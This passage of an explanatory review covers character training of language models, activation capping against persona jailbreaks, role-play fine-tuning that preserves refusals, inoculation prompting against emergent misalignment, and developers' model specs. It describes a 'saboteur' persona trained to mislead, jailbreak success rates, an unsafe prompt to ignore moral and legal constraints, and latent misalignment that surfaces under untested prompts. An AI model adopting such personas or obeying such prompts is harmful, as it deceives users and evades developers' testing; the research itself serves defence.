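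Imitating a persona can therefore give a model a firm default character, at least when the model speaks as itself throughout and the persona stays the same. Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probes also suggested that character training goes deeper than ordinary fine-tuning on a character's lines. But the method made the default firmer by replacing it. A modest amount of training replaced the original Llama's manner with a sarcastic or poetic one, and the method also worked for the saboteur. The experiments also don't show whether the model stayed versatile, for example whether the sarcastic model could still play a gentle nurse on request.

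Maiya and colleagues report that only the saboteur lost much ability, which may be because its constitution tells it to mislead people. But in their own figures, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, also fell, from 54.7% to about 47% with the loving persona and 48% with the one devoted to human flourishing. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than ten points with both personas.

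### The same characters at work

A follow-up experiment in May 2026 found that the characters held much less firmly when the models worked as agents than when they chatted. It used the released models, except the saboteur, and the same kind of classifier. In chat, the results were close to the original ones, with F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.91 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. As agents, the models each received a long system prompt with a list of tools, carried out a user's task through simulated tool calls, and finished by sending an email. On these emails, the classifier's F1 fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

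The models still showed some of the persona, since these scores are well above chance. Introspection still helped, since models with preference training alone scored only 0.18 to 0.26. The models showed more of the persona when they drafted the email without the agent set-up, so most of the loss seems to come from the agent format and some from the email itself.

The drop may overstate the problem. The classifier was trained on chat replies and could miss a persona that comes across differently in an email. An agent writing on a user's behalf also has good reason to leave out its own sarcasm. The experiment measured manner, but a model could write a bland email while still acting on its character's values.

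Character training can change a model's choices as well as its manner, though results vary between models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) measured how often models took the action that a standard economic formula for risk aversion recommends. With the best constitution, Gemma-4-31B went from almost never taking that action to taking it nearly as often as its teacher. No constitution raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B far above its starting point on the medium-stakes tests.

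Developers may be able to predict some of this spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained persona appears on the topics used in training with how often it appears on others. The relationship often follows a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(rate on other topics) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(rate on training topics) + b

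The larger the slope, a, the faster the persona's rate on other topics rises with its rate on the training topics. For an unsafe persona, the slope was steeper when training changed only three early layers than when it changed only three later ones. Limiting training to later layers might therefore help confine an unwanted persona to the topics it was trained on. But moving from chat to tool use is a different kind of shift from changing topics, so the linear relationship may not hold there.

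### Capping the drift

Activation capping leaves the weights alone and holds the default character in place only while the model is running. Lu and colleagues developed it because constant steering towards the assistant could damage a model's abilities. Capping acts only when an activation falls below a threshold on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far along the axis the activation lies, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 10 and the activation is at 7, the rule adds 3v to bring it up to 10. It leaves an activation at 12 unchanged.

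Lu and colleagues tried four thresholds, based on where 912,000 replies fell on the axis. The models had given these replies as themselves and in various roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the default character's average position, so the cap probably makes small adjustments to many ordinary replies. Capping a single layer did little. The best settings capped eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, all in the second half of the network.

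With these settings, harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% according to the paper, or "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary. Overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same jailbreaks and tests, so the results might be somewhat worse on new ones. The attacks had originally worked 65% to 88% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%.

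None of the four ability tests involved playing a character, which is where one would expect the cap to reduce performance. The cap responds to any move away from the assistant, so a smuggler character would trigger it whether the user was a novelist or a jailbreaker. Anthropic notes that steering towards the assistant made models more resistant to role prompts in general. A company could switch the cap off for fiction, but attackers would then claim to be writing fiction to avoid it.

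### Keeping refusals during role-play training

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the damage from role-play fine-tuning while keeping the improvement in role-play. Their method first looks for risky lines in a character's training data. It gives each line y, written in reply to x, two scores:

s_role = log (π_role(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

s_unsafe = log (π_unsafe(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

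All three probabilities come from the original model. For π₀ it has no system prompt, for π_role it has a description of the character, and for π_unsafe it has that description plus an instruction to ignore religious, moral and legal constraints. The method flags a line if s_unsafe is higher than s_role. Both scores divide by π₀, so the comparison depends only on π_role and π_unsafe. For example, the method flags a boast of Gaston's with a probability of 0.02 under the role prompt and 0.03 under the unsafe one.

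The model then trains on all the lines, with an added penalty for the flagged ones:

L = L_CE + λ · L_KL

L_CE is the usual loss for imitating the character. L_KL measures how far the model's probabilities on the flagged lines have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of that term. The model can still pick up Gaston's voice, but the loss penalizes large changes on the lines that look most like a disregard for rules.

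The table shows average refusal rates on plain harmful requests, with the role-play score in brackets. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Before role-play training | Ordinary role-play training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1% (21.5) | 73.0% (26.6) | 87.1% (26.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% (18.8) | 81.3% (26.4) | 92.0% (26.3) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% (19.9) | 91.4% (28.6) | 95.2% (28.7) |

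All three models kept nearly all of the improvement in role-play and more of their refusals. LLaMA's resistance to jailbreaks also fell less, from 78.8% before any role-play training to 62.5% instead of 46.1%. Much of the damage to refusals was therefore not necessary for playing the character well.

The penalty contributed more than the method for picking risky lines. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same share of lines chosen at random, LLaMA refused 82.9% of requests. About ten of the 14 points gained therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on any part of the data. Picking the risky lines added the other four points and avoided a small loss in role-play, where random selection scored 25.6.

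ROSE changes how a model selects its words without retraining it. It brought LLaMA's refusal rate back up to 94.5%, but the model kept less than half of its role-play gains.

As with the study's other results, it is unclear whether the role prompt was in use during the refusal tests. Staying close to the original model may not always help, either. It gave no consistent protection against jailbreaks in Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison of training objectives.

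### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the training answers unchanged, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and removes that instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* illustrates this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 trained on these answers normally used both habits on other subjects too. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

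The method also worked when the two habits came from separate examples. After training on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. After the same training with the instruction added to the Spanish half, it reliably replied in French.

The proposed explanation is that a model told "You always speak in Spanish" already expects Spanish, so it can fit the example without changing what it does in other contexts. The instruction has to describe the trait for this to work. A near-identical prompt that mentioned writing code but left out the errors did not protect a model from the effects of insecure code. In another experiment, researchers taught a model to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

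The same approach reduces emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply lowered it in models trained on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on answers expressing strange tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habits. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, rewarded a model for answers that were both playful and brief while prompting it to be brief. The model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts but learned almost none of the brevity.

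The instruction only works if the model follows it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce any, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The most effective of ten rewordings asked the model to act a part ("Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor") and produced more of the harmful behaviour than the original prompts had.

During role-play training, a role prompt could protect the default character in the same way, by giving a reason for a villain's menacing lines, while the model still learns the part. The inoculation experiments trained models on languages, code and preferences, so this still needs to be tested on a character's dialogue.

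However, inoculation doesn't remove a trait from the model. Inoculated models still showed broad misalignment when given the prompt "You write insecure code", even though that prompt had not appeared in training and did not ask for anything malicious beyond the code. A developer who tested such a model only with its usual system prompt could miss the misalignment.

### What developers ask of their models

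Companies also publish descriptions of how their models should behave in a role. These are aims, and a model may not meet them.

Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 in 2024, hoping to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. It considers a model's character a matter of safety as well as style, because character affects how the model responds to new and difficult situations. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 compares Claude to a good actor, who can take on another voice or persona while keeping the same underlying values and personality.

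OpenAI reaches a similar position in its *Model Spec* (2025), whose October version sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Root rules, which cover the most serious harms, come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Guidelines come last, and context is enough to override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing, so the model can set aside its guideline against it.

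OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity can change only if someone explicitly asks, and that they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A persona such as a pirate may therefore change the model's voice freely, but it may change what the model asserts only on request, and it may never change the root rules.

Under another *Model Spec* rule, which addresses drift, the model's own earlier messages carry no authority and shouldn't affect how it interprets higher-level principles. If the model wrote a villain's speech ten turns ago, that is no reason to treat a dangerous request as acceptable now. Lu and colleagues' insider trader, who kept answering unethical questions, shows why such a rule is needed.

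Sometimes the rules require a model to hold an assigned role against the user's wishes. OpenAI's first *Model Spec* describes a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints without revealing answers. The student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The ideal reply offers to work through it together and asks the student for the next step. A model that returned to its default character whenever a user asked would fail here, so a good test of whether a model can return to that character must account for who assigned the role.

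OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, partly because training can teach conflicting behaviour and partly because models sometimes generalise in unintended ways. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured compliance with 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

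They also published no separate score for role-play, and the prompts describe simple everyday situations without trying to trick the model. In one, a developer has set up "HaikuBot", which must answer everything with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. This tests whether the model keeps to an assigned format. Anthropic's aim of constant values has some indirect outside support, since Claude Haiku 4.5 took on assigned identities far less readily than Llama in Berczi and colleagues' tests. But reluctance to take on an identity is a poor measure of constant values, because a model can keep its values while playing a convincing character. A better test would have the model play a murderer well for an hour, then check whether it gives safe advice when the user asks about a real medicine without leaving the scene.
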